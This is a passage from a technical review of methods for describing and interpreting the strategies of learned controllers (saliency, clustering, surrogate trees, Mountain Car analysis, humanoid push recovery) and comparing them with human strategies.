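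The examiner first supplies a measure of the behaviour, $b$, such as how far a robot strays from a straight line, and a target value, $b^*$. The examiner also has to state how likely each situation $t$ is, written here as $P(t)$. For a controller that always does the same thing in the same situation, the method samples situations in proportion to

$$P(t)\,\exp\left(-\frac{(b(t)-b^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

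where $b(t)$ is the behaviour measured in a rollout. The constant $\sigma$ sets how close to the target a rollout has to come. The search starts from a random situation, changes it slightly and runs the controller again. If the new situation scores higher, the search moves there. If it scores lower, the search moves there only some of the time, with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two scores. After several thousand steps, the situations visited are a fair sample of those the examiner asked for.

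Zhou and colleagues applied this method to a simulated robot that had to cross an arena from the lower left corner to the upper right while avoiding obstacles. One controller was a planner that builds its path from random branches, and another was a network trained to imitate smoothed versions of that planner's paths. For each controller, they searched for scenes in which it kept closest to the straight line between the corners. The planner's average deviation from the line fell from 0.470 in ordinary scenes to 0.162 in the scenes found for it, but the network's fell only from 0.378 to 0.301.

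In the sampled paths, the network mostly went round obstacles on the left, even though nothing in the task favours either side. Zhou and colleagues restarted the search many times and found the same bias, so it was not an accident of sampling. They attribute it to chance in the demonstrations or the training, because the network's design is symmetric. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the training, so the restarts cannot show which of the two caused the bias. The network also passed very close to obstacles. This is easier to explain, because smoothing had pulled the demonstrated paths tightly round the corners.

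Looking for a controller's best runs can also expose a weakness. A hand-designed controller for a robot arm often failed to reach targets under a T-shaped divider. When Zhou and colleagues sampled its most successful reaches, every target lay on the left. After they increased the clearance around the divider, the successes appeared on both sides.

A simpler approach is to run the controller many times and keep the few runs with the most extreme behaviour. Zhou and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the number of runs. A small batch may contain no striking cases, and the top few runs from a large batch tend to be nearly identical. Their method avoids this, but it needs a simulator or some other way of setting up chosen situations. It also finds only behaviours that the examiner thought to measure, and if $P(t)$ is wrong, the sampled situations will not represent those the controller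 will face in use.

### Setting failed runs beside successful ones

An analyst can start from a controller's failures without a theory about which behaviour to look for. In *DynamicsExplorer*, He, Lee and colleagues (2020) examined a controller that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball from the outermost ring, through a series of gates, to the centre. The controller's network takes images as input and has a memory. Its designers trained it in simulation with one friction value and wanted to know how well it would perform with others, since nobody knew the real maze's exact friction.

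He and colleagues ran the controller 120 times, from 12 starting places with 10 friction values. To group the ball's paths, they measured how far each point on one path lies from the nearest point on another and averaged the distances. They drew each group as a shaded band on the maze. A second chart beside it showed the friction, distance, duration and speed for each group, so that anyone who selected a band could see the conditions behind it.

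Two kinds of failure stood out. In some runs the ball stuck in an outer ring, usually when friction was higher than in training. In others it rolled past a gate, usually when friction was lower. The engineer who had built the controller expected these effects of friction, but had assumed that the starting place would make no difference and was surprised that the runs that overshot started mainly from the top right of the maze. A chart of failures against friction alone would have confirmed the engineer's expectation and hidden this pattern. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, since there were only ten runs from each starting place.

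He and colleagues next compared a run that overshot with one that did not, both from similar starting places. The ball moved at different speeds in the two runs, so comparing them frame by frame would have been misleading. The researchers instead used *dynamic time warping*, which stretches and compresses the two recordings until the ball's positions match as well as possible. Just before the gate, the run that overshot contained one extra tilt command in one direction, which left the maze less tilted to the right than in the successful run.

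They then trained the controller for another 300 steps with the ball always starting at the top right, and it stopped overshooting. The same repair took around 10,000 more steps when the ball started in random places. They tested the repaired controller on the same starting places and friction values that had revealed the fault, so the test shows that the fault was gone under those conditions, but not how the controller would perform under others.

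He and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. They found a pattern of activity that preceded the overshooting. The six closest matches in the other recordings all came from the unrepaired controller and showed overshooting near the same gate. They could link internal activity to the ball's position only at particular places in the maze. For this controller, comparing paths and conditions led to a usable diagnosis more easily than examining internal activity did.

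### Grouping states and runs

To describe a strategy, the examiner has to decide which situations belong together. One way is to group them by the network's internal activity. Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states for each of several Atari-playing networks, along with the activity of the last layer before the output. They reduced this activity to 50 numbers per state, then used t-SNE to place the states on a flat map, with states that produce similar activity close together. They coloured the map by quantities such as the estimated value or the amount of oxygen left, and drew arrows to show the moves from state to state.

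In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel up one side, so that the ball gets above the wall and scores repeatedly with little risk of a miss. The map of the Breakout network contained a set of clusters in which the network was digging on the left. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was open, and all the arrows leading out passed through a single point. A person would describe the strategy in a similar way, as digging first and then keeping the ball on top. The map also showed the same states recurring when few bricks remained, which suggests that the network was stuck in a routine that no longer worked.

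Grouping by internal activity can reveal a category nobody would have listed beforehand. One Breakout cluster, for example, existed because of a bug that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. But the clusters are unlabelled, so Zahavy and colleagues interpreted them using hand-coded features, such as the position of the ball and whether a tunnel was open. The layout can also mislead, because t-SNE preserves close neighbours much better than long distances. The gap between two distant clusters and the size of a cluster both mean little.

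A controller can have a separate cluster for a situation without making good use of the distinction. In Seaquest, the network's activity was different when the submarine had a diver aboard, but its estimate of future reward did not rise when a diver was aboard or available. The game gives a large bonus for surfacing with six divers. This network never collected more than two, so it never received the bonus. It mostly shot at enemies, which anyone who knew the game would recognize as only half of the strategy. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

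In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) grouped whole runs instead of single states, using only recordings. Their controller plays battles in the computer game StarCraft II, where it has to destroy the enemy's command centre. On some maps it can first capture a Starport, a building that provides aircraft the enemy cannot shoot down. They described each moment of each run with 51 features, such as whether aircraft were present or ground units were advancing. They then grouped the runs by the conditions that arose and the order of the actions.

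To describe each group, they used *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of their templates is

$$F(C \wedge X(G_{[0,d;\,r]}(A))).$$

It means that at some point condition $C$ holds, and that from the next step the controller takes action $A$ for at least a share $r$ of the following $d$ steps. A program fills in the template with every available condition and action and scores the results. The score compares $p$, the share of the group's runs in which the statement is true, with $q$, the share for an agent that acts at random:

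$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Comparing the runs with random play removes statements that are true for uninteresting reasons. In one group, 72 percent of runs had no enemy Starport, but so did 54 percent of the random agent's runs, because many maps do not include one. That statement scores only 0.07. In another group, the command centre fell in 72 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent under random play, so that statement scores about 1.8.

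Sequeira and colleagues tested the method on a hand-written expert whose six rules they knew, which is a better check than asking whether the output looks reasonable. The descriptions matched the rules well. In one group, for example, aircraft attacked the command centre while the ground units stayed where they were. However, the test was favourable because they had chosen some of the features with the expert's rules in mind, which would not be possible with an unknown controller.

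The trained controller destroyed the command centre in 13 percent of runs, compared with 52 percent for the expert. In 158 of the 900 runs that Sequeira and colleagues grouped, it used the expert's sequence of the Starport first and then an attack from the air. In the largest group, of 535 runs, its units usually went for a secondary target and then wandered around the middle of the map. Sequeira and colleagues interpret the wandering as indecision, arguing that a purposeful tactic would have shown up as a formula, but this holds only if their features could express the purpose. The program also produced formulas for a group of just two runs, and they sensibly declined to interpret those.

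### Marking the inputs that affect an action

Grouping shows what a controller does in a situation but not which inputs led to it. A *saliency map* scores each input by its effect on the network's output and, for an image, displays the scores as bright and dark areas. The most direct version measures how much the output changes when one input changes very slightly:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial \log \pi(a|s)}{\partial s_i}\right|,$$

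where $s_i$ is one input and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of the chosen action. With named inputs, the scores depend on units. A change of one metre per second is not comparable to a change of one radian, so the examiner should first scale each input by its usual range.

A map's meaning depends on which output it was computed for. Zahavy and colleagues computed theirs for the network's estimate of future reward, so their maps show what affects that estimate, not what affects the choice between actions. One Seaquest map highlighted a diver, and the submarine then shot at the diver. The map showed that the diver's pixels affected the estimate, but the recorded action was needed to show that the network responded to the diver as it would to an enemy.

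A saliency map can also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Huber and colleagues tested for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. Maps that depend on the training should change, and these did, but they changed too little when the last layers were randomized. Those layers turn image features into values for particular actions, so the maps could not be used to distinguish the reasons for going left from the reasons for going right. Even a map that passes this test shows only which inputs the output is sensitive to. Establishing that one of those inputs causes a behaviour requires an experiment that changes the input.

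Most studies apply saliency to a few frames from a finished controller, which makes it easy to pick frames that fit a story. Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead track it throughout training. They label the objects in a fixed set of 50 inputs, such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks, and add up the saliency that falls on each object:

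$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S} R_k(x)\,R^{(k)}_j(x).$$

$R_k(x)$ is the contribution of internal unit $k$ to the output for input $x$, and $R^{(k)}_j(x)$ is the contribution of object $j$ to that unit. The set $S$ contains the units that together account for 90 percent of the total. Repeating the calculation at intervals gives a curve for each object that shows when the network began to rely on that object.

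Selder and colleagues applied this to Atari games, to versions of Pong with different rewards, and to a simulated human arm driven by 26 muscles. They found that different training algorithms led to different patterns of reliance, and that some networks came to depend on redundant senses. They also tested behaviour in two versions of Pong with a second ball, which carried no reward in one version and earned points when it bounced off the paddle in the other. They gave 20 trained agents 100 trials each in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls, and compared its choices with the saliency on each ball. Checking saliency against behaviour improves on reading a few bright patches by eye. However, the fixed inputs must show every object without overlap, so the curves leave out moments when one object hides another.

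### Charting what a high level selects

In a hierarchical controller, the high level's choices already describe the strategy coarsely. If the high level selects from a list of skills, the examiner can record which skill it selects and when.

Merel, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Visuomotor Control of Humanoids*, built such a controller for a simulated human body with 56 separately controlled joint movements. They first trained low-level networks to reproduce short clips of recorded human motion, then cut each clip into 0.09-second fragments. The high level receives an image from a camera on the body and measurements of the body's posture and motion, and selects the next fragment. In one task, the humanoid had to navigate a maze and collect balls. The high level chose from 183 fragments of six clips: standing, running, turning left, turning right, and two of walking while turning.

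One of two charts that Merel and colleagues drew for one trained humanoid plots the current fragment against the next, with larger circles for more common transitions. The 183 fragments allow 33,489 possible transitions, too many to read individually, so they also shaded the chart by clip, which groups the transitions into 36 blocks. Most transitions stayed within one clip or one type of movement. The high-level controller did not use some of the fragments for starting to run from a standstill and for turning left and right, and used the fast walk-and-turn movements instead.

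The second chart is a timeline of the selected fragments, with a green line each time the humanoid collected a ball. It shows that the high-level controller kept returning to one fragment of the standing clip, which would not be obvious from the first chart.

The charts show that this humanoid relied on brisk walking turns to collect balls in the maze, whereas a person might suggest running between rooms and slowing down to turn. On a simpler task, Merel and colleagues found that the high-level controller easily ignored extra movements unrelated to getting around. An unused skill may be unnecessary, or the high-level controller may not have tried it enough in training to learn its use. To find out, someone would have to force the controller to use that skill or remove the one it uses most.

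A skill's name may not describe what the body does when the skill is selected. "Standing" describes the clip that a fragment came from, and Merel and colleagues did not train the fragments to follow one another. When the high level selects a standing fragment in the middle of a stride, the body may brake, regain its balance or do something else, so frequent use of that fragment does not mean that the humanoid spent its time standing still. An examiner should watch what the body does after each common selection before naming it on the chart. The timescale also matters, because a person's strategy for the maze is made up of rooms and turns, which last for many fragments.

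Saliency can also help explain why a controller selects a particular fragment. Merel and colleagues computed it for the high-level controller, which chooses the fragment, and found that the edges of the balls and walls consistently had a strong effect on the choice. This fits a strategy of steering towards balls and around walls.

Other high levels, such as Vallon and Borrelli's, output a position or a region, which the examiner can plot on a map. The hardest case is a high level that outputs a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The examiner then has to start the low level from the same state with different lists and observe what the machine does with each.

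### Fitting a readable copy

A *surrogate policy* is a readable imitation of the original controller, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a short program. One branch of a tree for the model car might be "if the next corner is less than two metres away and the speed is above three metres per second, slow down". A driving instructor would state a rule in much the same form, which makes surrogates attractive for comparison with a human strategy.

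Saulières, whose survey covers papers up to 2024, lists 17 works that fit decision trees, nine that fit graphs and five that fit programs. The three most recent surrogates on the list, from 2023 and 2024, are two graphs and a program. A tree shows only the decision at a single moment. In a graph, each node typically stands for a kind of situation and each arrow for a move to another, so it can show a sequence such as digging a tunnel and then playing above the wall.

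To fit a tree, the examiner records the states the original controller visits and the actions it takes, then trains the tree to predict the actions from the states. It is best to then run the tree as the controller, record what the original network would do in the states the tree reaches, add these states and actions to the data, and fit the tree again. Otherwise the tree may recover from drift as badly as the network that Qiao and colleagues trained on demonstrations.

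However readable the tree is, it describes the original only as far as the two behave alike. *Fidelity* measures how far that is. For separate actions, the usual figure is the share of states in which they agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s_i)=\pi(s_i)],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate, $\pi$ is the original, and the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. The states should be ones that played no part in the fitting. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the average difference takes the place of the count.

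A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still be useless. If a car drives straight ahead 95 percent of the time, a surrogate whose only rule is "drive straight ahead" has a fidelity of 95 percent but leaves the track at the first corner. The examiner should therefore compute fidelity separately for straights, gentle bends and hairpins, and for the moments before a failure. If a tree agrees with the network in 99 percent of states on straights but only 70 percent in hairpins, its rules for hairpins are not reliable evidence of how the network drives there.

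Small disagreements also add up. At 99 percent agreement, the surrogate and the original differ on about four actions in a 400-step run. If these differences are independent, the surrogate matches the original at every step in fewer than 2 percent of runs, and a single different action can put the machine in a situation that the original would never have reached. It is therefore worth running both from the same starting states and comparing where they go and which runs fail. If the surrogate gets round a corner where the original crashes, it cannot explain the crash, even though it may drive better.

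A larger tree usually improves fidelity but is harder to read, and readability was the reason for fitting it. A tree with a thousand branches is little easier to inspect than the network. Training a readable policy from the start and letting it run the machine removes the question of fidelity, but this is only an option when designing a new controller.

The same check applies to any written description of a strategy, including the formulas from StarCraft II. Sequeira and colleagues describe one group of the expert's runs as cautious. The group's leading formulas, in which the ground units do nothing for 200 steps, were true in only 34 to 45 percent of its runs. The description may still be fair, since some units captured a building first and then stopped. But an examiner who read the formulas without the percentages would mistake them for a general rule.

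### Matching the method to the question

The choice of method depends on what the examiner wants to know and whether the controller has named inputs, value estimates or separate levels.

| Question | Method | Controllers it suits | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the action change with two known quantities? | Action map | Few named inputs, no memory | Whether the plotted combinations occur in real runs |
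| What does it do when the choice matters most? | HIGHLIGHTS | Separate actions with value estimates | Whether dangers it has not learned about are missing |
| When does it show a particular behaviour? | RoCUS | Any that can run repeatedly in chosen situations | Whether the assumed likelihood of situations is realistic |
| What sets failed runs apart? | Comparison of failed and successful runs, as in DynamicsExplorer | Any that can run under varied conditions | How many runs support each pattern |
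| Which situations does the network treat alike? | Map of internal activity | Neural networks open to inspection | Whether the names given to clusters fit the recordings |
| What sequences does it follow over a whole run? | Grouped runs with temporal logic | Any with recordings and suitable features | How many runs fit each formula |
| Which inputs affect the action? | Saliency map, at one moment or through training | Neural networks, especially those that use images | Which output it refers to, and whether it depends on the trained weights |
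| Which skills does the high level use, and when? | Transition chart and timeline | Hierarchical controllers with a list of skills | What the machine does after each selection |
| What rules approximate the whole policy? | Surrogate tree, graph or program | Any that can supply actions for many states, preferably with named inputs | Fidelity in each kind of situation and over whole runs |

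## Stating the human strategy and measuring how closely the controller follows it

The examiner has to write down what a sensible driver would do before looking at the controller's strategy, because a knowledgeable person can find a reason for almost anything in the strategy once they have seen it. For example, they could explain early braking as caution and late braking as an attempt to carry speed. To be usable, a prediction must include the situation, the expected action or target, the tolerance, and the result that would count against it.

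### A car that has to back up

Mountain Car is a standard test problem with a human strategy short enough to write as a formula. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The documentation of a widely used version, Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, gives the change in velocity at each step as

$$v_{t+1} - v_t = 0.001a - 0.0025\cos(3x_t),$$

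where $x$ is the car's position, $v$ is its velocity, and $a$ is $-1$ for a push to the left, 1 for a push to the right and 0 for no push. The cosine term is the pull of gravity along the slope. The bottom of the valley is at about $x = -0.524$, the left-hand wall is at $-1.2$, and the goal is at 0.5.

A person looking at the valley will probably say that the car needs a run-up. Energy explains why, and turns the remark into a rule. Treat the steps as continuous time and define

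$$E = \frac{v^2}{2} + \frac{0.0025}{3}\sin(3x).$$

The first term is the energy of motion and the second is the energy of height. The rate of change is

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = v\,(0.001a - 0.0025\cos 3x) + 0.0025\,v\cos 3x = 0.001\,a\,v.$$

Gravity cancels out. The engine adds energy when it pushes in the direction the car is moving and removes energy when it pushes the other way. It can add at most 0.001 per unit of distance.

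Climbing from the bottom to $x = 0.5$ takes $\frac{0.0025}{3}(\sin 1.5 + 1)$, or about 0.00166 units of energy. Driving straight there covers 1.024 units of distance, which supplies only about 0.00102 units of energy, so the car stalls at about $x = -0.24$, just over a quarter of the way.

The human rule is therefore to push in the direction of motion. This keeps $av$ from being negative, so the engine never pushes against the car's motion. From rest at the bottom, a first push to the right takes the car to position $-0.24$, and pushing left on the way back takes it as far as the wall. There it has about 0.0012 units of energy from height alone. The run to the goal adds another 0.0017, so the car gets over the top with plenty of energy to spare.

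This large margin also makes the rule slower than necessary. A car at rest at about $x = -0.85$ can already reach the goal by pushing right all the way, so backing up to the wall wastes time. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, searched for short formulas that solve a version of the problem. The human rule, "push along the velocity", reached the hilltop, but slightly longer formulas got there in fewer steps.

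### Writing the prediction down

The description "it needs a run-up" is too vague to test, because every controller that gets out of the valley must have built up speed somehow. *BASIL* (2025) describes a Mountain Car controller made of five readable rules as momentum-based, which would be true of any successful controller. One of the five rules is more informative because it pushes right whenever the velocity is positive, which is half of the human rule.

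A prediction that could fail might look like this:

| Part | Example for Mountain Car |
|---|---|
| Situation | The car is moving faster than 0.01 per step and is not on its way up the left slope |
| Expected action | A push in the direction of motion |
| Tolerance | Exceptions in up to 5 percent of such steps |
| Counts against it | More exceptions than that, or five in a row |

The thresholds are examples, and another examiner might choose different ones, but they must be set before anyone sees the controller's actions. The table omits the left slope, because turning back early can help there, and very low speeds, because the direction of motion is about to change. The examiner should report how many of the recorded steps the prediction does not cover. If it does not cover most of them, even perfect agreement on the rest is weak evidence that the controller follows the human strategy.

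Explanations written after seeing a controller's actions go wrong most easily at low speeds. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) extracts rules from a tree model for Mountain Car and then explains them. In one rule, the car has almost stopped on the left, and the best action is to push right, which increases its momentum. This explanation is sensible, but if the car is still creeping left, the human rule calls for a push to the left, and a reader with no threshold for "almost stopped" could approve of either action.

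### Manuals, experts and recordings

The human strategy can come from an instruction manual, an expert, or recordings of people doing the task. A manual, like the racing schools' lessons, gives the rule in words but usually omits the numbers, which an expert can supply. Recordings contain numbers for everything, including people's delays and mistakes.

The three can differ even for a problem as simple as Mountain Car. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) gave 20 students a five-minute introduction that included the solution, then had them advise a learning controller. Ten students suggested a push to the left or right for the next step, and the other ten approved or disapproved of the controller's last action. Each student had half a second per step, adjustable by a quarter. The researchers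 scored the advice against the rule of pushing in the direction the car is already moving.

The students' suggestions matched the rule almost twice as often as their verdicts did. The wrong suggestions clustered in the middle of the range of positions and velocities, where the correct push changes direction. Bignold and colleagues attribute them to late key presses rather than misunderstanding. That is plausible, since the students had all just heard the solution. If so, a strategy copied from these recordings would include late reversals that none of the students would have recommended.

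Bignold and colleagues also call the rule optimal, but Hein and colleagues' results contradict this, at least for their version of the problem. A student who had worked out when to turn back early would have received a lower score for it. Any study that scores behavior against a written rule runs this risk.

Asking an expert "What would you do here?" before showing the controller's action may produce a better answer than asking "Does this look right?" afterwards. The time pressure in this trial makes the gap between suggestions and verdicts larger than it would be for someone reviewing a drawing at a desk, because a late verdict applies to the wrong action. The students who gave verdicts also approved 66 percent of the time on average, which Bignold and colleagues interpret as a bias towards praise. Some of that approval may have been deserved, since the controller was learning as it went.

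### Counting agreement and weighting it

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of visited states in which the controller does something the human strategy allows:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\pi(s_i) \in H(s_i)].$$

This is the fidelity formula with the written human strategy in place of the surrogate. The states $s_1, \ldots, s_N$ are those from the controller's rollouts that the strategy covers, and $H(s_i)$ is the set of actions the strategy allows. If the strategy gives a target, such as a position on a track, $H(s_i)$ is the range within the stated tolerance of that target.

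Agreement with the human rule should be compared with a baseline, because a controller can agree with the rule in many steps and still never reach the goal. For example, a controller that starts at the bottom of the valley and always pushes right rocks back and forth between $x = -0.524$ and $-0.24$ forever. It moves right half the time, so it agrees with the rule in 50 percent of steps.

The second measure gives more weight to the states in which a wrong action would cost more:

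$$A_w = \frac{\sum_i w(s_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(s_i)\in H(s_i)]}{\sum_i w(s_i)}, \qquad w(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) - \min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The weight has the same form as the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS, except that $Q^*$ assumes the best actions after the first one. The values should not come from the controller being examined, because its estimates of danger may be wrong.

These values are easy to compute for Mountain Car. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023), in *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, divided position and velocity into 1,000 intervals each and computed a value for both pushes in every combination. The resulting policy took about 96 steps on average to reach the goal. Each step subtracts one point from the score, so the difference between the two values is the number of steps added by the wrong push.

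The next table shows what an average can hide, using 1,000 steps by an imaginary controller and two assumptions about how harmful a wrong push is.

| | Steps | In agreement | Agreement | Cost of a wrong push, case A | Cost of a wrong push, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving fast | 900 | 882 | 98% | 1 | 1 |
| Near a turning point | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.1 | 20 |
| All steps, unweighted | 1,000 | 922 | 92.2% | | |
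| All steps, weighted by cost | | | | 97.4% | 58.0% |

The unweighted figure is 92.2 percent in both cases. In case A, the controller departs from the rule mostly where the direction of the push hardly matters, because the car is about to stop anyway. In case B, the same departures occur where one push decides whether the car makes it over the hill. Reporting the two situations separately makes the 40 percent figure hard to miss, but distinguishing the cases requires measuring how much each departure affects the outcome. Separate evidence is still needed to determine whether the controller or the human rule made the better choice.

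In Mountain Car, a single step can matter a great deal. Bignold and colleagues' formula allows either push when the velocity is zero. According to the energy calculation, a car that starts at rest at the bottom and first pushes right has to reverse twice before it reaches the goal. If it first pushes left, it gets only to about $x = 0.19$ on its next climb and has to reverse three times. The extra swing across the valley takes more than 30 steps, but both cars score 100 percent because they follow the formula perfectly.

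For most machines nobody can compute $Q^*$, but with a simulator the examiner can stop a run at a disagreement, force the human's action for one step, let the controller carry on, and compare the result with the original run. Counting runs as well as steps also helps, because a hundred disagreements may all come from the same few turning points, which makes them closer to a handful of observations.

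### How people recover from a push

Balance is a harder case because people combine several strategies within a second or two. Robotics researchers usually distinguish four strategies. In *Unified Push Recovery Fundamentals*, McGreavy, Yuan and colleagues set a measurable threshold for each, using the *centre of mass* (the average position of the body's weight) and the motion of the feet.

| Strategy | What the person does | Sign that it is in use |
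|---|---|---|
| Ankle | Turns the ankle to shift the pressure under the foot | Heel no more than 1 cm off the ground |
| Hip | Bends at the hip, so that the swing of the upper body counteracts the fall | Normalised angular momentum above 0.1; deliberate swaying reached 0.49 |
| Toe | Rises onto the toes, which turns some forward speed into height | Centre of mass rising faster than 2 cm a second; rising as fast as possible reached 12.7 |
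| Step | Moves a foot to make a new base of support | Toe off the ground and foot moving |

They pushed four people at the base of the spine, 15 times each, with a device that measured the force. The people did not know when each push would come or how hard it would be. The pushes ranged from 12.1 to 55.5 newton-seconds (N s), which is force multiplied by duration. Motion-capture cameras recorded the recovery.

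McGreavy and colleagues ranked the four actions by the largest push people withstood using each one, with the ankle lowest and the step highest. They labelled each trial with the highest-ranked action in it, so a trial in which someone rose onto their toes for most of the recovery and finished with a small step counts as a "step" trial. This convention is reasonable, but the percentage of "step" trials doesn't measure how long people spent stepping.

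People used the lower-ranked actions for small pushes and added others as the pushes grew. For large pushes, they skipped the weaker actions and used the stronger ones immediately. This pattern is specific enough to serve as a written prediction for a robot. However, the evidence comes from only four people, whom the experimenters had told to return to their starting position if they could do so without stepping. Without that instruction, they might have stepped more readily.

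### What a learned controller did

In *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues used trial and error to train a controller for a simulated Valkyrie, a 137-kilogram humanoid robot built by NASA. A neural network chose target angles for 11 joints 25 times a second, and a simple low-level controller turned these into joint torques. During training, they applied random pushes to the robot's pelvis.

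Yang and colleagues report that the robot used all four strategies. After a forward or backward push of 24 N s, it used the ankle and hip strategies. At 72 N s it also tilted its feet, and at 240 N s it also stepped, taking eight steps. The robot added the stronger actions in the same order as people do, but it still used the weaker ones at 240 N s, whereas people skipped them after large pushes.

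The eight steps are harder to judge because no one in the human trials faced a comparable push, so there is no human behaviour to compare them with. The hardest push in those trials would change the speed of a 60-kilogram person by about 0.9 metres a second, whereas a 240 N s push changes Valkyrie's by about 1.75.

The hip strategy shows why the threshold has to be set first. Yang and colleagues mark it as present for every push they list, including the smallest, without giving a numerical criterion. Yuan, McGreavy and colleagues, in *Decoding Motor Skills of AI and Human Policies*, analysed a controller trained in the same way and concluded that it hardly used the hip strategy. They mapped the activity of its 175 internal units, coloured each moment by strategy, and found few hip points and no clear hip cluster. They suspect that the hip motion is a by-product of other movements. Both papers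 call the controller's behaviour human-like. Applying McGreavy and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, suitably scaled for the robot, would have shown that one of the two descriptions of hip use was wrong.

Theory can also supply a prediction, though not necessarily a human one. The *capture point* is the place where a falling body would have to put its foot to come to a complete stop:

$$x_{\text{capture}} = x + v\sqrt{z/g},$$

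where $x$, $v$ and $z$ are the position, speed and height of the centre of mass, and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. While this point lies under the feet, no step is necessary. For Valkyrie, which has 13 centimetres of foot on either side of its centre of mass, Yang and colleagues calculate that a step becomes necessary above about 53 N s.

The robot withstood 72 N s without stepping. (One of their tables gives this limit as 240, but the recorded foot positions show the eight steps.) The formula assumes that the centre of mass stays at the same height, which is not true when a robot tilts onto its toes. People depart from the formula in the opposite direction. McGreavy and colleagues found that people stepped even after pushes that never moved the capture point outside the feet in their simulation. Using the formula as the human strategy would therefore predict too few steps for people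 and too many for the robot.

### The reported fit above 90 percent

Yuan and colleagues go further than listing strategies. They argue that people and the learned controller follow the same principle, which is to move the centre of mass as smoothly as possible. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes. Their *minimum-jerk* controller plans a path $x(t)$ from the body's present motion to a resting place, over a duration $t_f$, that minimises

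$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^{t_f}\left(\frac{d^3x}{dt^3}\right)^2 dt.$$

They report that this controller matches the data they collected from both people and the robot with a coefficient of determination above 90 percent. This coefficient, $R^2$, is one minus the squared error of the fit divided by the squared variation of the data around its mean, so 1 is a perfect fit. The detailed figures support the claim only for the robot:

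| Strategy | Robot, horizontal $R^2$ | Robot, vertical $R^2$ | Human, horizontal $R^2$ | Human, vertical $R^2$ | Human, horizontal squared error (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.022 |
| Hip | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.075 |
| Toe | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.623 |
| Step | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.560 |
| All | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.366 |

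The last column comes from McGreavy and colleagues, who had already fitted the same kind of controller to people. Its squared errors rank the strategies in the opposite order from the human horizontal $R^2$. The ankle strategy fits best by squared error and worst by $R^2$, and the reverse is true of the toe strategy. This is probably because the body hardly moves in an ankle recovery, so even a tiny error is a large share of the movement. Both measures are valid, but someone who chose between them after seeing the results could call either strategy the better match.

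Even the robot's 0.95 is easier to reach than it sounds. Unless a limit on speed or acceleration applies, the path with the least jerk is a fifth-degree polynomial, and the position, velocity and acceleration at the start and end determine its six coefficients. Yuan and colleagues took the starting values from the data and fitted the duration $t_f$ to it. For recoveries that involved a step, a separate program supplied the end point. Any smooth recovery that starts and finishes in the right places will lie fairly close to such a curve.

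A comparison with rival explanations would help show how strongly the 0.95 supports minimum jerk. Yuan and colleagues say they tried several other controllers and models of the body, all of which fitted worse, but they give no figures for them. The 0.95 would be weak evidence if a simple spring-like controller had reached 0.93, and much stronger evidence if it had reached only 0.5.

The fit also compares people and the robot only indirectly. Each is compared with minimum-jerk motion, using a separately fitted duration, so both could resemble that motion and still differ considerably from each other. The fit does not test the choice of strategy either. When McGreavy and colleagues tuned the duration for speed instead of resemblance to people, the minimum-jerk controller stopped stepping in cases where people had stepped. A more direct test would give people and the robot pushes scaled to their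 size, label both sets of responses using the same thresholds, and compare the labels push by push.

### Resemblance that the designers put in

A controller's agreement with people is weaker evidence about what it has learned if its reward or its body already required that agreement. Yang and colleagues rewarded the robot for keeping its torso upright, its centre of mass at a set height above the middle of its feet, and its weight even on both feet. They used the capture point to set the target horizontal speed and the range of training pushes, which ran from half to twice the theoretical limit. A robot trained this way will stand up straight again after a push, much as a person does, but this is almost no evidence about what it has learned.

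The four strategies are more interesting because the reward has no term for any of them, and some of its terms penalize them. Rising onto the toes reduces the reward because it moves the centre of mass vertically, and bending the torso also reduces it. The robot must have used these movements because staying on its feet gained more reward than they lost. But Valkyrie may not have had many other ways to stay upright. It has human-like legs and flat feet, and it could not have waved its arms because Yang and colleagues locked its upper body.

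The smoothness that Yuan and colleagues measured has a similar explanation. The reward has no term for jerk, but it penalises power use and rewards slow vertical motion, which both tend to favour smooth paths. The controller's motion may match people's because both follow the same principle, or because the controller moves a heavy body and has an incentive not to waste energy.

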